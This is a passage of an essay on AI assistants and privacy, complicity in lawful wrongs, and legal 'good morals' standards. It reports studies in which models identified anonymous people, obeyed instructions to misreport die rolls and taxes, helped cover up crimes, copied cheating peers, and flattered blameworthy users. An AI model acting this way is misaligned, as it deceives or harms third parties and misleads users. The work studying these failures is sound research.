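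The U.S. Supreme Court had accepted a similar idea, "practical obscurity", in 1989. A CBS reporter and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press had asked the FBI for the criminal records of four brothers named Medico, whose company Pennsylvania investigators thought had won defence contracts through a corrupt congressman. The FBI released the records of the three dead brothers but not that of Charles, who was still alive. Anyone could have assembled much the same list by visiting enough courthouses and sheriffs' offices. The justices nevertheless held unanimously that Charles Medico had a privacy interest in keeping those records scattered, and that his FBI record would reveal little about the government's conduct. The U.S. Department of Justice, which won the case, called the ruling a "strikingly broad victory" in *Reporters Committee Decided Broadly* (1989), because the Court had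 exempted such records from disclosure as a category.

That victory has made journalists' work harder. The News Media & The Law's *Out of sight, out of bounds* (2009), which the losing side published, points out that arrests without prosecutions can show how officials use their power. It also describes a man who asked for documents that the government had given him years earlier. An appeals court turned him down, partly because he couldn't show that they were still freely available.

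The 1989 decision limits what federal agencies must hand over. It doesn't stop a private person from collecting records at every courthouse, and fewer people now need to go in person. Ardia notes in *Privacy and Court Records* that court files contain social security numbers and the names of sexual assault victims, and that the files are becoming less obscure as they get easier to search.

### Carpenter and the police

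In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a phone company's records of where a customer's phone has been. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that such records expose a person's "familial, political, professional, religious, and sexual associations". Justice Kennedy replied in dissent that records of card payments and phone calls can reveal even more, and police could get those without a warrant. He was probably right about what they reveal, but that is at least as good a reason to require a warrant for those records as it is to let police get location records without one.

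The Court extended *Carpenter* in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). Police investigating a robbery had obtained up to two hours of Google's location records for phones near a credit union. The government argued that obtaining records for so short a period wasn't a search. The justices rejected this argument six to three (Macdonald, 2026, *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone's location trail*).

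None of this helps the woman against her former partner, because the Fourth Amendment restricts only governments. (Whether they may simply buy such data is disputed.) Justice Alito, dissenting in *Carpenter*, warned that the decision might mislead people into thinking the Court could protect them from private companies.

### What Docusearch sold

In 1999 Liam Youens, a New Hampshire man, ordered information about Amy Boyer from Docusearch, an online investigation firm. Over six weeks he paid $20 for a search for her date of birth, $45 for her social security number, $30 for her home address and $109 for her workplace address. A subcontractor got the workplace address by phoning Boyer and lying about who was calling and why. On 15 October Youens drove to Boyer's workplace, shot her dead as she left, and killed himself.

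Boyer's mother sued Docusearch, and in *Remsburg v. Docusearch, Inc.* (2003), New Hampshire's Supreme Court held that investigators who sell a person's information have a duty to take reasonable care not to expose that person to unreasonable risk. The court reasoned that stalking and identity theft are foreseeable enough to create this duty, especially when the investigator doesn't know the client or the client's purpose. It was answering legal questions from a federal judge, so it didn't decide whether Docusearch had been careless.

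The same court held that Boyer's work address wasn't private, since the public could see where she worked. Her estate therefore couldn't sue for intrusion on her privacy over the address, but the duty of care still applied to its sale. This is the most useful part of the ruling, because the danger to Boyer depended on who wanted the address, and selling only public facts would not have reduced it. Courts in other states don't have to follow the decision.

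### Before a stalking law applies

Stalking is a crime in every American state. The statutes typically require repeated acts aimed at a particular person that frighten or seriously distress that person, or would have that effect on a reasonable person. The main federal statute also requires an intent to kill, injure, harass or intimidate, and California's requires a credible threat.

A man who quietly compiles one profile and hasn't yet gone near the woman may therefore have committed no offence. If he is planning to attack her, the profile could later be evidence against him, but preparation alone is usually not a criminal attempt. A court order can help earlier. In California, for example, a domestic violence restraining order normally forbids the man to try to find out where she lives. But she would have to get the order first, and someone who has managed to disappear may not want to start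 a court case against him.

### Europe's rule and its household exemption

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects information about identifiable people even when it is public. A company that compiled the woman's profile would need a legal ground, such as a legitimate interest that her interests don't outweigh, and would normally have to tell her within a month. Facts that reveal her religion get extra protection. The EU's Court of Justice recognised the aggregation problem in *Google Spain* (2014). It reasoned that a search for someone's name produces a structured overview of that person's life that would have been very hard to piece together before, and it gave people a right to have some results removed.

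The GDPR doesn't apply to an individual's purely personal or household activities. Without this exemption, people would need a legal ground for keeping an address book. Someone who publishes can lose the exemption. In 2003, under an earlier version of the law, a Swedish parish volunteer, Bodil Lindqvist, found that it didn't cover her web page about her colleagues, which mentioned that one of them had hurt her foot.

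The former partner doesn't want to publish anything. If he keeps the profile on his own laptop, he can argue that the exemption covers him. If it does, the woman has less protection against him than against anyone else, even though he is the person she has most reason to fear. But the exemption doesn't cover companies that supply the means for personal activities, so the company behind an AI agent might be legally responsible for the profile even if he isn't.

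### A journalist, a tenant and a former partner

In *A Taxonomy of Privacy* (2006), the privacy scholar Daniel Solove treats aggregation as a harm in its own right because it reveals things that people didn't expect to reveal when they gave out the separate facts. So "it was all public anyway" is a poor excuse. When the woman told some shoppers about a streetlamp, she didn't expect to be helping someone find her asleep.

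In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), Helen Nissenbaum argues that each social setting has norms about who may pass on what information, to whom and on what terms, and that passing information on violates privacy when it breaks those norms. A doctor may discuss a patient's drinking with a specialist but not with the patient's employer.

Like the former partner, the people in these two examples compile public facts. A journalist compares a councillor's property records with his planning votes and finds that the councillor has been voting to enrich himself. A tenant looks up a landlord's lawsuits and safety violations before signing a lease.

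All three are aggregating information, so Solove's account can't distinguish between them until we weigh the harm against the value of the result, as he accepts we must. The man could also wrong the woman without aggregating anything. If the newsletter had printed her new address, he would still wrong her by using it to turn up at her door.

Nissenbaum's account handles these cases better. Voters are entitled to know how a councillor makes money from his office, and cities publish safety violations partly for tenants. But the norms of parish life don't allow a man to use a parish newsletter to find someone who is hiding from him. The account also suggests that the tenant should compile only facts that bear on the lease, such as the landlord's faulty boilers, and leave out where he worships.

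Norms are hard to rely on when they are bad or missing. Landlords may be used to tenants who ask no questions, for example, and there is little settled custom about what an AI agent may look up. Nissenbaum would judge a norm by whether it serves the purposes of its setting, such as providing safe housing. This is sensible, but under this test people who disagree about what journalism is for will also disagree about privacy.

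### Names for a few dollars

Youens spent $204 on a woman whose name he already knew. Language models can now often supply the name.

Identifying people in anonymous data used to take specialists. In 2008, two researchers matched anonymous Netflix customers to their film ratings elsewhere. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, gave AI agents a version of this task. Given only two imprecise ratings, GPT-5 picked the right customer out of 1,000 in 79.2% of cases, compared with 56.0% to 60.2% for the older method and 53.3% for Claude 4.5.

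Ordinary writing can also reveal who wrote it. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 system that extracted personal traits from pseudonymous accounts with 85% to 92% accuracy. The paper's own agent correctly named 226 of 338 users (67%) of the forum Hacker News, at a cost of $1 to $4 per person, and 90% of the names it gave were right. These users had openly linked their accounts to their real names before the researchers removed the links, and Lermen and colleagues say that most pseudonymous accounts would be much harder to identify.

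In October, *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested 15 configurations of newer models on 822 invented interviews, each based on public information about a real person. The best five identified 47% to 48% of the people. Six configurations were right 89% to 97% of the time when they gave a name with high confidence, so a user can often tell which answers to trust. These people had also talked about themselves publicly, on Reddit. Someone who says little online is harder to find, but other people can still publish information about them, as happened to the woman in the church newsletter.

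### What a law-bound agent could compile

Suppose the former partner gives a law-bound agent the woman's name and asks what she is doing these days. In most American states, it could send him everything in the table within minutes, and add that she finishes work at nine on Tuesdays. It wouldn't lie on the phone to get information or buy her social security number. Watching her for him every week might count towards stalking in some states, so a single thorough search would carry less legal risk. California's deletion system might not affect the agent, because an agent that reads public pages afresh for each request has no stored profile to delete.

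In New Hampshire, a human investigator doing the same work would owe the woman reasonable care, so a law-bound AI would probably have to ask the man why he wanted the information. He could say that he was an old friend.

An assistant could avoid all this by refusing to look up any named person. That would slow the journalist down and might hurt the tenant more, since landlords can already buy screening reports on tenants and few tenants can afford an investigator. It would also hurt the woman if she wanted to check whether the man had moved to her city.

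Telling a model to protect privacy is a milder measure. Ko and colleagues found that this reduced identification but also made agents worse at their legitimate tasks. In Wen and Li's test, a privacy instruction cut average identification accuracy from 75.1% to 21.6%, but in 37% of the answers that withheld a name, the model had already found it. Lermen and colleagues doubt that companies can reliably detect misuse, because each step looks like ordinary searching or summarising.

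An assistant can do better than the law-bound agent without guessing everyone's motives. It can give the tenant the landlord's court cases but leave out his home address. If a man says he has lost touch with an old friend, it can offer to write a note that a mutual acquaintance could pass on. If he really is an old friend, he would lose very little by this.

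## Helping users wrong other people lawfully

A man who asks an assistant to find a woman in hiding intends to do the worst part himself. Most users who want help with a lawful wrong would also carry it out themselves, since the assistant only writes something and the user decides to send it. There is little law on how responsible the helper is for the wrong, but philosophers have studied the question in some detail.

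### Four requests

Suppose that four people each tell an assistant what they want and why.

- A man who is spending Saturday with his lover wants messages to send his wife from an invented conference, including a dull panel to complain about.
- A man whose wife sings in a choir on Thursdays wants an affectionate message that will make her doubt whether the other singers like her, so that she stops going.
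- A waitress wants an email telling her manager that she has food poisoning, because she would rather go to a concert. A colleague will have to cover her shift.
- A man who sold his company for $3 million wants help with a form. A charity pays vets' bills for people who earned less than $20,000 in wages last year. He earned none, the form doesn't ask about savings, and the fund runs out every autumn.

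In most places no law forbids a man from lying to his spouse about a conference to hide an affair. The affair itself is still a crime in a few American states, though prosecutors hardly ever charge anyone. He would risk a perjury charge if he repeated the lie under oath in a divorce case.

The choir message comes closer to a crime. One message isn't enough for England's offence of controlling or coercive behaviour, but the twentieth in a series could be part of it. Californian courts can also issue restraining orders against people who control a partner through a pattern of such conduct.

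If the waitress claims sick pay, she is getting money by a false statement, which is very minor fraud. If she loses the day's wages instead, her manager may fire her but probably has no grounds to sue.

The dog owner's answers are all true, and applicants generally have no duty to volunteer information that a form doesn't ask for. His position would be weaker if the form asked about his finances in general and he mentioned only his lack of wages, because that would be a half-truth.

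A law-bound agent would therefore help all four, after advising the waitress to take the day unpaid.

### Accomplices need a crime

A getaway driver is guilty of robbery because someone else committed one. Under American federal law, an accomplice must do something to further a crime and intend that it take place. Civil law has a similar rule for people who knowingly give substantial help to someone committing a tort. Both rules generally require an underlying legal wrong, so if the husband breaks no law by sending the choir message, helping him write it is usually lawful too.

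Whether the same help is lawful can also depend on the state. Someone who invents the conference might in theory be an accomplice to adultery in a state where adultery is a crime, but not in a state where it isn't, though the wife is equally deceived in both.

Legislators can make it a crime to help someone do something lawful. In 1961 Parliament decriminalised suicide in England and Wales, and in the same Act it made helping someone commit suicide a crime. It needed a separate offence because the ordinary rules on accomplices would no longer apply. But legislators have not made it a crime to help a man deceive his wife, and the practical reasons for not criminalising adultery apply to his helpers too.

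### What makes a helper complicit

In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz discusses the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945. Thousands of airmen took part, and the city would still have burned if almost any one of them had stayed behind. Kutz holds each of them accountable anyway, because each intentionally did his part in what they were doing together, whether or not his part made a difference.

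Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, start from contribution instead. For them, a helper is complicit if she voluntarily contributes to someone else's wrongdoing and knows that she is doing so, or is to blame for not knowing. She doesn't have to want the wrong to succeed, though it is worse if she does. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a set of notes on the book, gives their account of blame as a formula:

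blame = (*R* × *B* × *C*) + (*R* × *S*)

*B* is how bad the main wrong is, *C* is how much the helper contributes to it, and *S* is how far she shares the wrongdoer's purpose. *R* is her responsibility for helping, which depends on whether she acted voluntarily and what she knew. A bank teller who hands over money at gunpoint has an *R* of zero, so she bears no blame. A locksmith who knowingly sells tools to a burglar bears some blame, even if he doesn't care whether the burglary succeeds.

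Nobody can measure these quantities, so the formula is only a way of keeping track of them. Badness doesn't appear in its second half, so taken literally, sharing the aim of a fib would add as much blame as sharing the aim of a murder, unless *S* already accounts for how bad the aim is.

Helpers often say that somebody else would have helped if they hadn't. Bernard Williams gave the best-known example in 1973. George, a chemist who needs work but hates chemical weapons, can take a job in a weapons laboratory, and a keener man will get it if he refuses. On Kutz's view, this hardly affects George's accountability if he takes the job. On Lepora and Goodin's view, it can reduce his blame, because his contribution isn't essential, but can't remove it entirely.

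A user can replace one assistant with another in seconds. But an assistant's developer decides how it will answer millions of people, and no other company can offset that decision as easily. Some users also couldn't do the job on their own.

| Request | How bad the wrong is | What the assistant adds | Could the user manage alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibi | Serious, since the wife plans her life around a lie | Convincing detail | Yes, but less convincingly |
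| Choir message | Serious, since she may lose her friends | The persuasion itself | Perhaps not |
| Sick email | Minor, though a colleague loses an evening | Three sentences | Easily |
| Charity form | Moderate, since someone else's dog may go untreated | Help with paperwork | Easily |

All four users explained themselves, so the cases don't differ in whether the assistant knew what it was helping with. If the first man had asked only for a funny complaint about a dull panel, the assistant would have had no reason to suspect anything, and a human helper in its place wouldn't have been complicit.

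Philosophers disagree about whether software can share an aim or deserve blame, but the developer can still use these factors to decide which requests matter most. The choir message is clearly the worst of the four. The case would be worse if the husband instead gave an agent access to his account and told it to get his wife out of the choir by Christmas. The agent would then choose the lies, read her replies and try again, as a willing human collaborator would.

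### Delegating dishonesty

Giving a machine a goal instead of a script also seems to make people more willing to cheat. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had Americans report ten die rolls that only they could see, for one cent per point. Always reporting a six would earn 60 cents, while honest reports would earn 35 cents on average. Some of the 597 participants reported the rolls themselves, and the others had a machine do it.

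| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| By themselves | 95% |
| By telling the machine what to report for each roll | About 75% |
| By choosing example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| By setting a dial between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

In a second experiment, with 801 people, those in the three machine groups could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty rates were almost the same.

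The last figure may overstate how many people wanted the machine to lie, since the researchers counted any setting short of full accuracy as at least partial cheating. Someone who turned the dial a little towards profit may not have thought of it as asking for a lie. But Köbis and colleagues explain the result in the same way, saying that a vague instruction spares people from seeing themselves as dishonest.

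The researchers then had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for both human and machine agents. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and people didn't request significantly more cheating from machines than from humans. The agents differed much more in how they responded. Köbis and colleagues report that when the instructions called for cheating on every roll, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time, and Llama 3.3 79%.

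A further experiment used a tax task instead of dice. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and had to declare their earnings. The Red Cross received 35% of what they declared. Across the two tasks, human agents carried out about 25% to 40% of the fully dishonest instructions, although they lost money by refusing. The models carried out about 95% in the die task and 60% in the tax task.

Warnings reduced the models' compliance, but an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's message, worked better than a general reminder about fairness and integrity. This is discouraging for developers because they can't write a separate ban for every lie someone might tell a spouse.

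The stakes were a few cents, and the models are now old. The tax experiment supports the compliance result in a different setting, but no outside team seems to have repeated the die-roll experiments directly. Related tests of newer models find large differences between companies. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) reports that when agents were ordered to help cover up crimes for a company's profit, Amazon's Nova 2 always complied and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 always refused. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) tested whether agents copy cheating teammates, and found that every agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and none running on Claude Opus 5.5 did. Neither experiment involved lawful favours like the four here, but together they make it hard to argue that machines must do whatever they're told.

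### Telling users they are right

An assistant can also contribute to a wrong by encouraging it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared answers from 11 models with human ones and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One set of questions came from 2,000 posts on the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged every one of these posters to be at fault, but the models took the poster's side in 51% of cases on average. They also endorsed 47% of a set of plans and actions involving deception, lawbreaking or other harm.

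Three experiments with 2,405 people then tested the effects of such endorsement. In two of them, participants imagined being in the wrong in a quarrel and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their conduct. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that gave one of these two kinds of reply.

| Experiment | Belief in being right, after approval | Willingness to repair the conflict, after approval |
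|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, human-like or machine-like replies | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined quarrel, replies said to come from a person or an AI | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real quarrel, live chat | 25% higher | 10% lower |

The percentages compare people who got approval with people who got disapproval, because the experiments had no neutral group. Some of the effect may therefore come from criticism making people more willing to apologise, rather than flattery making them less willing. People also rated the approving replies as better and were more willing to use the AI again, so a company that trains its models on users' ratings has a reason to keep the flattery.

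Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, also found flattery in newer models. They tested ChatGPT-5.3 and three competitors on similar posts. Three of the four were sycophantic more often in the consumer app than through the API, which programmers and most researchers use. ChatGPT's overall rate was 81.6% in the app and 63.6% through the API. DeepSeek was less sycophantic in its app, mainly because it less often cleared both sides of the same quarrel of blame when each told the story separately (43% of cases, compared with 82.3% through the API).

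Some of these rates may be too high. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, rewrote human criticisms to acknowledge the other person's point of view. Standard measures then scored the criticisms as more sycophantic, although nearly all still said the poster was wrong. This is a good objection to measures that count validation and softened criticism, which Klem and Peters included in their overall rates. But it doesn't explain why a model would clear both sides of the same quarrel, or why it would side with someone thousands of readers might blame.

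Flattery's effect on people's willingness to repair a conflict still needs an independent replication. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed real conflicts with a flattering chatbot. A banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong made them trust it less, but no readier to apologise. The experiment's team overlaps with the earlier study's, so it isn't independent, and it can't confirm that flattery made people less willing to apologise, because everyone used the flattering chatbot.

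### The case for helping

Refusing can also be a mistake. People often lie to protect something that is nobody else's business. The waitress might be going to a job interview or a clinic. A woman might need a made-up conference as cover because she is seeing a divorce lawyer and is afraid of her husband. If the assistant demanded a reason, she would have to write down the secret she is trying to keep, and her husband's lawyers might later obtain it.

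The assistant also hears only one side. This is usually a reason to distrust the user's account, but people sometimes leave out facts that would justify their actions. The husband may know that somebody in the choir is selling his wife pills and be too ashamed to say so. An assistant that has just met him can't guess this, though a family friend might have.

His freedom to run his own marriage also matters. Waldron's right to do wrong protects people from interference but doesn't entitle them to help, so a refusal doesn't violate it. But if people write most of their letters with an assistant, they may come to need a company's approval for what they say at home. They may also find it insulting to be questioned about what a letter is for, and it is humiliating to be lectured about your wife by a product you pay for, especially if it has misunderstood. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith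 and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's description of how its models should behave, lists unrequested moralising and needless suspicion among an assistant's faults.

These arguments make a good case for writing the waitress's email without asking questions, but a much weaker one for writing the choir message. The wife, too, has a private life and a marriage to run, and the message is meant to leave her with less freedom. An assistant that supplies the persuasion is also not much like a pen. If the husband asked a friend to write the message, the friend could say no, and the husband would have little reason to feel insulted.

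Training assistants to consider everyone affected can make them fairer to people like her. Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, had a small model list the people involved in a quarrel, imagine which replies each would find unacceptable, and learn to prefer replies that nobody would veto. After training, it endorsed 34.1% of blameworthy users, down from 75.0%. But the model has to imagine the wife's objections from her husband's account, so the method can't supply facts that he leaves out.

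### Refusing, commenting and helping silently

An assistant can refuse, or it can help with or without comment. It could also pretend to help by writing a deliberately unconvincing alibi, but that would deceive the user, who might rely on it. Askell and colleagues rule this out for Claude, which may keep its reasons to itself but should make clear that it isn't helping.

The assistant does best to help with the waitress's sick email without comment, because the wrong is small and she may have a better reason for missing work than the one she gave. At most, it could offer a version that says only that she can't come in.

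For the charity form, it seems right for the assistant to mention that the fund runs out each autumn and ask whether he still wants to apply, then fill in the form truthfully if he does. Cheng and colleagues' results give some reason to think such remarks can work, since people who met with disapproval were more willing to put things right. The wording matters too. Isley and colleagues' participants rated criticism written by people 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale when it acknowledged the other person's view, though the same change barely improved criticism written by models.

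The assistant should refuse to write the choir message, because adding a comment to the husband would not help his wife if he sent the message anyway. It could instead offer to help him tell her that he misses her on Thursdays, if that is the problem, or explain what worries him about the choir.

The alibi is a harder case. Inventing the conference would help the man mislead his wife about something she would certainly want to know, and refusing would burden him little, since he could make up a panel himself in ten minutes. That seems reason enough to refuse. But the assistant can refuse only because he mentioned the affair, and next time he may leave it out. The assistant will then write the messages without knowing what they are for.

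## Where the law itself asks what is moral

A law-bound agent that writes the choir message doesn't have to consider whether the message is cruel, because in most places that doesn't affect whether it is lawful. Some laws do depend on a moral judgment. They forbid conduct, or make a bargain unenforceable, because it is "unfair", "unconscionable" or "contrary to good morals", and judges decide case by case what those words cover. Lawyers call such tests open-textured standards. Where one applies, an act may be unlawful because it is wrong, so an agent can't obey the law without knowing something about morality.

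### Good morals in Germany

Section 138 of Germany's Civil Code makes a transaction void if it is contrary to good morals (*gute Sitten*). Its second paragraph specifically covers usury, in which someone exploits another person's predicament, inexperience, poor judgment or serious weakness of will to get a return clearly out of proportion to what they give. Because this exploitation is hard to prove, judges often rely on the general rule in the first paragraph instead. Under that rule, they usually treat a consumer loan as immoral if its interest rate is twice the market rate or 12 percentage points above it.

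The best-known case under section 138 began in 1982, when a bank had a 21-year-old woman guarantee her father's business debts up to 100,000 marks. She had no vocational training and earned 1,150 marks a month in a fish factory, and a bank employee told her that she wasn't taking on any great obligation. Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, at first upheld the guarantee, reasoning that adults know guarantees are risky. In 1993 the Constitutional Court told the civil court to consider how unequal the two sides had been, and the civil court then held the guarantee void.

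Under Section 826, anyone who intentionally harms another person in a way contrary to good morals must pay compensation, even if the two have no contract. The Bundesgerichtshof's *VI ZR 252/19* (2020) applied it to Volkswagen, whose software detected emissions tests and kept nitrogen oxides within the legal limit only during a test. The claimant had bought a used car from a dealer, so he had no contract with Volkswagen, and he may never have thought about emissions approval.

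The judges defined immoral conduct as conduct that offends the sense of decency of everyone who thinks fairly and justly. Breaking a duty and causing a loss isn't enough. The conduct must be especially reprehensible because of its aim, its means, the attitude behind it or its consequences. Volkswagen's aim, profit, was legitimate. But it had pursued that aim by deceiving the licensing authority for years, without caring that officials might take its customers' cars off the road. The judges thought this as bad as deceiving the customers directly. Volkswagen had to take the car back and refund the price of €31,490, minus the value of the 52,229 km he had driven out of the 280,000 km the car had left when he bought it:

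€31,490 × 52,229 / 280,000 = €5,873.90

He got €25,616.10. Later buyers of other diesels found section 826 harder to use. The Bundesgerichtshof held in *VI ZR 433/19* (2021) that a manufacturer doesn't act immorally merely by fitting emissions controls that vary with the temperature. Even if the controls are illegal, a buyer has to show something worse, such as that the people responsible knew they were illegal.

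A test based on the decency of fair-minded people depends heavily on which people the judges have in mind. In 1936 Germany's highest court declared that "good morals" took their content from National Socialism. Since 1958 the Constitutional Court has required judges to read the phrase in light of the basic rights in the postwar constitution. Hart called the morality a society actually accepts its "positive morality". A good-morals clause can give that morality legal force, however bad it is, unless judges have another standard to correct it by.

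### A stereo in Washington

American courts can refuse to enforce an "unconscionable" contract, which roughly means one too unfair for a court to support. The leading case is the D.C. Circuit's *Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture Co.* (1965). Ora Lee Williams was raising seven children in Washington on $218 a month from the government. The furniture store knew this, because the back of her contract listed that income and her social worker's name. In April 1962, when she had paid her account down to $164, the store sold her a stereo for $514.95. She soon fell behind, and the store sued to take back everything she had bought since December 1957.

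It relied on an obscure clause that divided each payment among all her purchases in proportion to what she owed on them. The stereo raised her total debt to $678. After she had paid *P* dollars of that, she would still owe this much on her older purchases:

$164 × (1 − *P* / 678)

The amount reaches zero only when *P* is 678, so she would own none of the older goods outright until she had also paid for the stereo. If the store had applied her payments to the oldest debts first, $164 would have paid them off.

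The first appeals court to hear the case considered the store's conduct wrong but lawful. It wrote, "We cannot condemn too strongly appellee's conduct", but ruled for the store because it could find no legal ground for helping Williams. It suggested that Congress pass a law.

The federal appeals court disagreed. Judge J. Skelly Wright held that judges could refuse to enforce an unconscionable contract without waiting for Congress, and set out a test that lawyers now divide into two halves. The procedural half is whether the customer had a meaningful choice, given her bargaining power, education and how well the seller hid the terms. The substantive half is whether the terms unreasonably favour the seller. To decide this, Wright adopted the standard of whether they were extreme "according to the mores and business practices of the time and place". He sent the case back to the trial court to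 apply the test, so the appeals court didn't decide whether Williams's own contract was unconscionable.

Judge Danaher, dissenting, thought the buyer had known exactly where she stood. He also pointed out that shops selling on credit to people on welfare take a risk and set their prices to cover it. That is a fair defence of high prices, but it does little to justify a clause that put five years of household purchases at risk over a stereo.

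Most claims of unconscionability fail. *Upgrading Unconscionability* (Boliek 2022) classified 364 decisions that cite *Williams*. Leaving aside disputes over arbitration clauses, courts accepted 54 claims and rejected 156, a success rate of about 26%. In decisions citing a leading Californian case, they accepted 24 and rejected 93, or about 21%. These figures cover only disputes that reached a judge, and most harsh contracts are never challenged in court.

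*Consumer Protection and the Illusory Promise of the Unconscionability Defense* argues that consumers will keep losing because the unconscionability doctrine is meant for outliers that shock the conscience, and most bad deals are not that extreme. Russell (2019), in *Unconscionability's Greatly Exaggerated Death*, is more hopeful and reports that judges across the country have rewritten or voided payday loans, overdraft fees and mortgages because of their price. Both can be right, since a claim that succeeds a quarter of the time will still produce many wins.

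Even a customer who wins may gain little. *Unconscionability as a Sword* explains that the doctrine has traditionally been only a defence, though California now allows some consumers to sue on it. A customer who has already paid in full therefore often has no claim. In a 1969 New York case, a couple on welfare had agreed to pay $1,234.80, including credit charges, for a freezer worth about $300. The judge found the contract unconscionable and excused them from paying any more, but the seller kept the $619.88 they had already paid.

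### Fairness to consumers

In 1964 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) listed three signs that a practice is unfair, including that it is "immoral, unethical, oppressive, or unscrupulous". In 1980 the FTC told two senators that it had never relied on this sign alone and never would, because truly unethical conduct almost always injures consumers or violates public policy. That reason is doubtful if the injury has to be large, since a company that times an offer for when a widower's grief is worst may take only $20 from him.

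Congress put the injury test into the statute in 1994. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 45* (2018), the Commission may call a practice unfair only if it meets three conditions:

1. It causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.
2. Consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury themselves.
3. Benefits to consumers or to competition don't outweigh it.

One company's servicemen used to take customers' furnaces apart and refuse to reassemble them until the customers bought parts or services. The customers lost money, couldn't easily avoid the loss once their furnaces were in pieces, and gained nothing in return. A small loss to each of many people can also count as substantial, but emotional harm ordinarily doesn't. Public policy may serve as evidence of unfairness but not as the main reason for finding it. The statute still uses the word "unfair", but the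 test is now close to a cost-benefit analysis, which makes it easier to apply and leaves out humiliation almost entirely.

The Commission can order a company to stop an unfair practice. But to win a civil penalty under this section, it generally has to show that the company violated an existing rule or an earlier order, so a company that invents an unfair practice may escape a fine.

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive keeps more of the moral language. Besides its rules on misleading and aggressive selling, it has a general ban on practices that fall short of "professional diligence" and are likely to materially distort the average consumer's decisions. Germany's version, in the German Law Archive's translation, defines professional diligence as the care one can reasonably expect of a business, "commensurate with good faith and having regard to market practices". A judge must therefore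 consider what an honest trader would do as well as what traders usually do. But the directive expressly leaves questions of taste and decency to national law.

### Good faith

Oliver Wendell Holmes wanted lawyers to keep law and morals apart, and he thought the two were most obviously confused in contract law (Schmitz, 2006). A large part of the reason is good faith, which American law requires in carrying out every contract. For sales of goods, good faith means being honest and following reasonable standards of fair dealing.

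In a 1991 case, a tenant had the right to buy its building cheaply if the landlord refused to discuss financing improvements. The tenant asked for financing without mentioning that clause, perhaps hoping that the landlord had forgotten it. Judge Richard Posner held that deliberately exploiting such an oversight would be bad faith, although before a contract exists people may profit from knowing more than the other side. By that rule, Hector Organ was allowed to keep quiet about the peace when he bought his tobacco, because he had no contract yet.

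Countries differ on how widely a duty of good faith applies. Germany's Civil Code requires good faith in performing every obligation, and German courts extend the duty to negotiations. England's House of Lords held in 1992 that a duty to negotiate in good faith was "inherently repugnant to the adversarial position of the parties". Under an EU directive, a standard term in a consumer contract is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it significantly unbalances the parties' rights and obligations against the consumer. The EU's Court of Justice has told judges to consider whether a seller dealing fairly could reasonably assume that the consumer would have agreed to the term in individual negotiations. This test comes very close to requiring the seller to consider the term from the consumer's position.

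### One washing machine

Suppose a woman who has recently moved to a new country needs a washing machine and has no savings. An online shop sells her one for $25 a week over two years, or $2,600. Other shops charge $650, so she is paying about 196% interest a year. Under paragraph 31 of the contract, if she misses a payment, the shop may also take the bed she bought from it last summer and has fully paid for. The shop states the price clearly and tells no lies. Assume no law caps the price or the interest.

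| Test | Price | Clause about the bed | What she might get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 138 | Very probably immoral | Void along with the rest | Her money back, less something for her use of the machine |
| Section 826 | Immoral only if the shop's conduct was especially reprehensible | The same | Damages |
| Unconscionability | Possibly unconscionable | Probably unconscionable | A court that won't enforce the contract, or part of it |
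| FTC unfairness | Probably fair, since she could see it and she got credit | Already banned by a specific rule | An order against the shop, perhaps a refund |
| EU directive on commercial practices | Probably fair if clearly stated | Possibly unfair if hidden | An order against the shop, perhaps compensation |
| Good faith | Rarely a reason to change an agreed price | Probably unfair under the EU's rules on standard terms | A contract without the clause |

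The bed clause is harder to defend than the price under most of these tests. In the United States, rejecting it hardly requires a moral judgment any more, because an FTC rule of 1984 forbids lenders and shops that sell on instalments from taking most household goods as security for anything except the goods' own price. Moral standards often become rules like this after enough sellers have abused the same trick. In an American state without a price cap, a law-bound agent working for the shop would delete paragraph 31 and might well keep the price.

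### Knowing what judges will condemn

O'Keefe and colleagues concede in a footnote that law-following AIs will need at least "descriptive ethical reasoning" to understand what the law is. They also consider having an agent act on its prediction of how a court would decide, as long as the prediction doesn't assume that the agent will bribe the judge or hide evidence. They note that this works badly for rules that bind the government but rarely come before a court.

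Anthropologists practice descriptive ethics when they learn exactly what a village finds shameful, which they can do without feeling that shame themselves. A law-bound agent likewise has to know that German judges condemn loans at twice the market rate, but it doesn't have to share their view, and it can use that knowledge to lend at 1.9 times the market rate.

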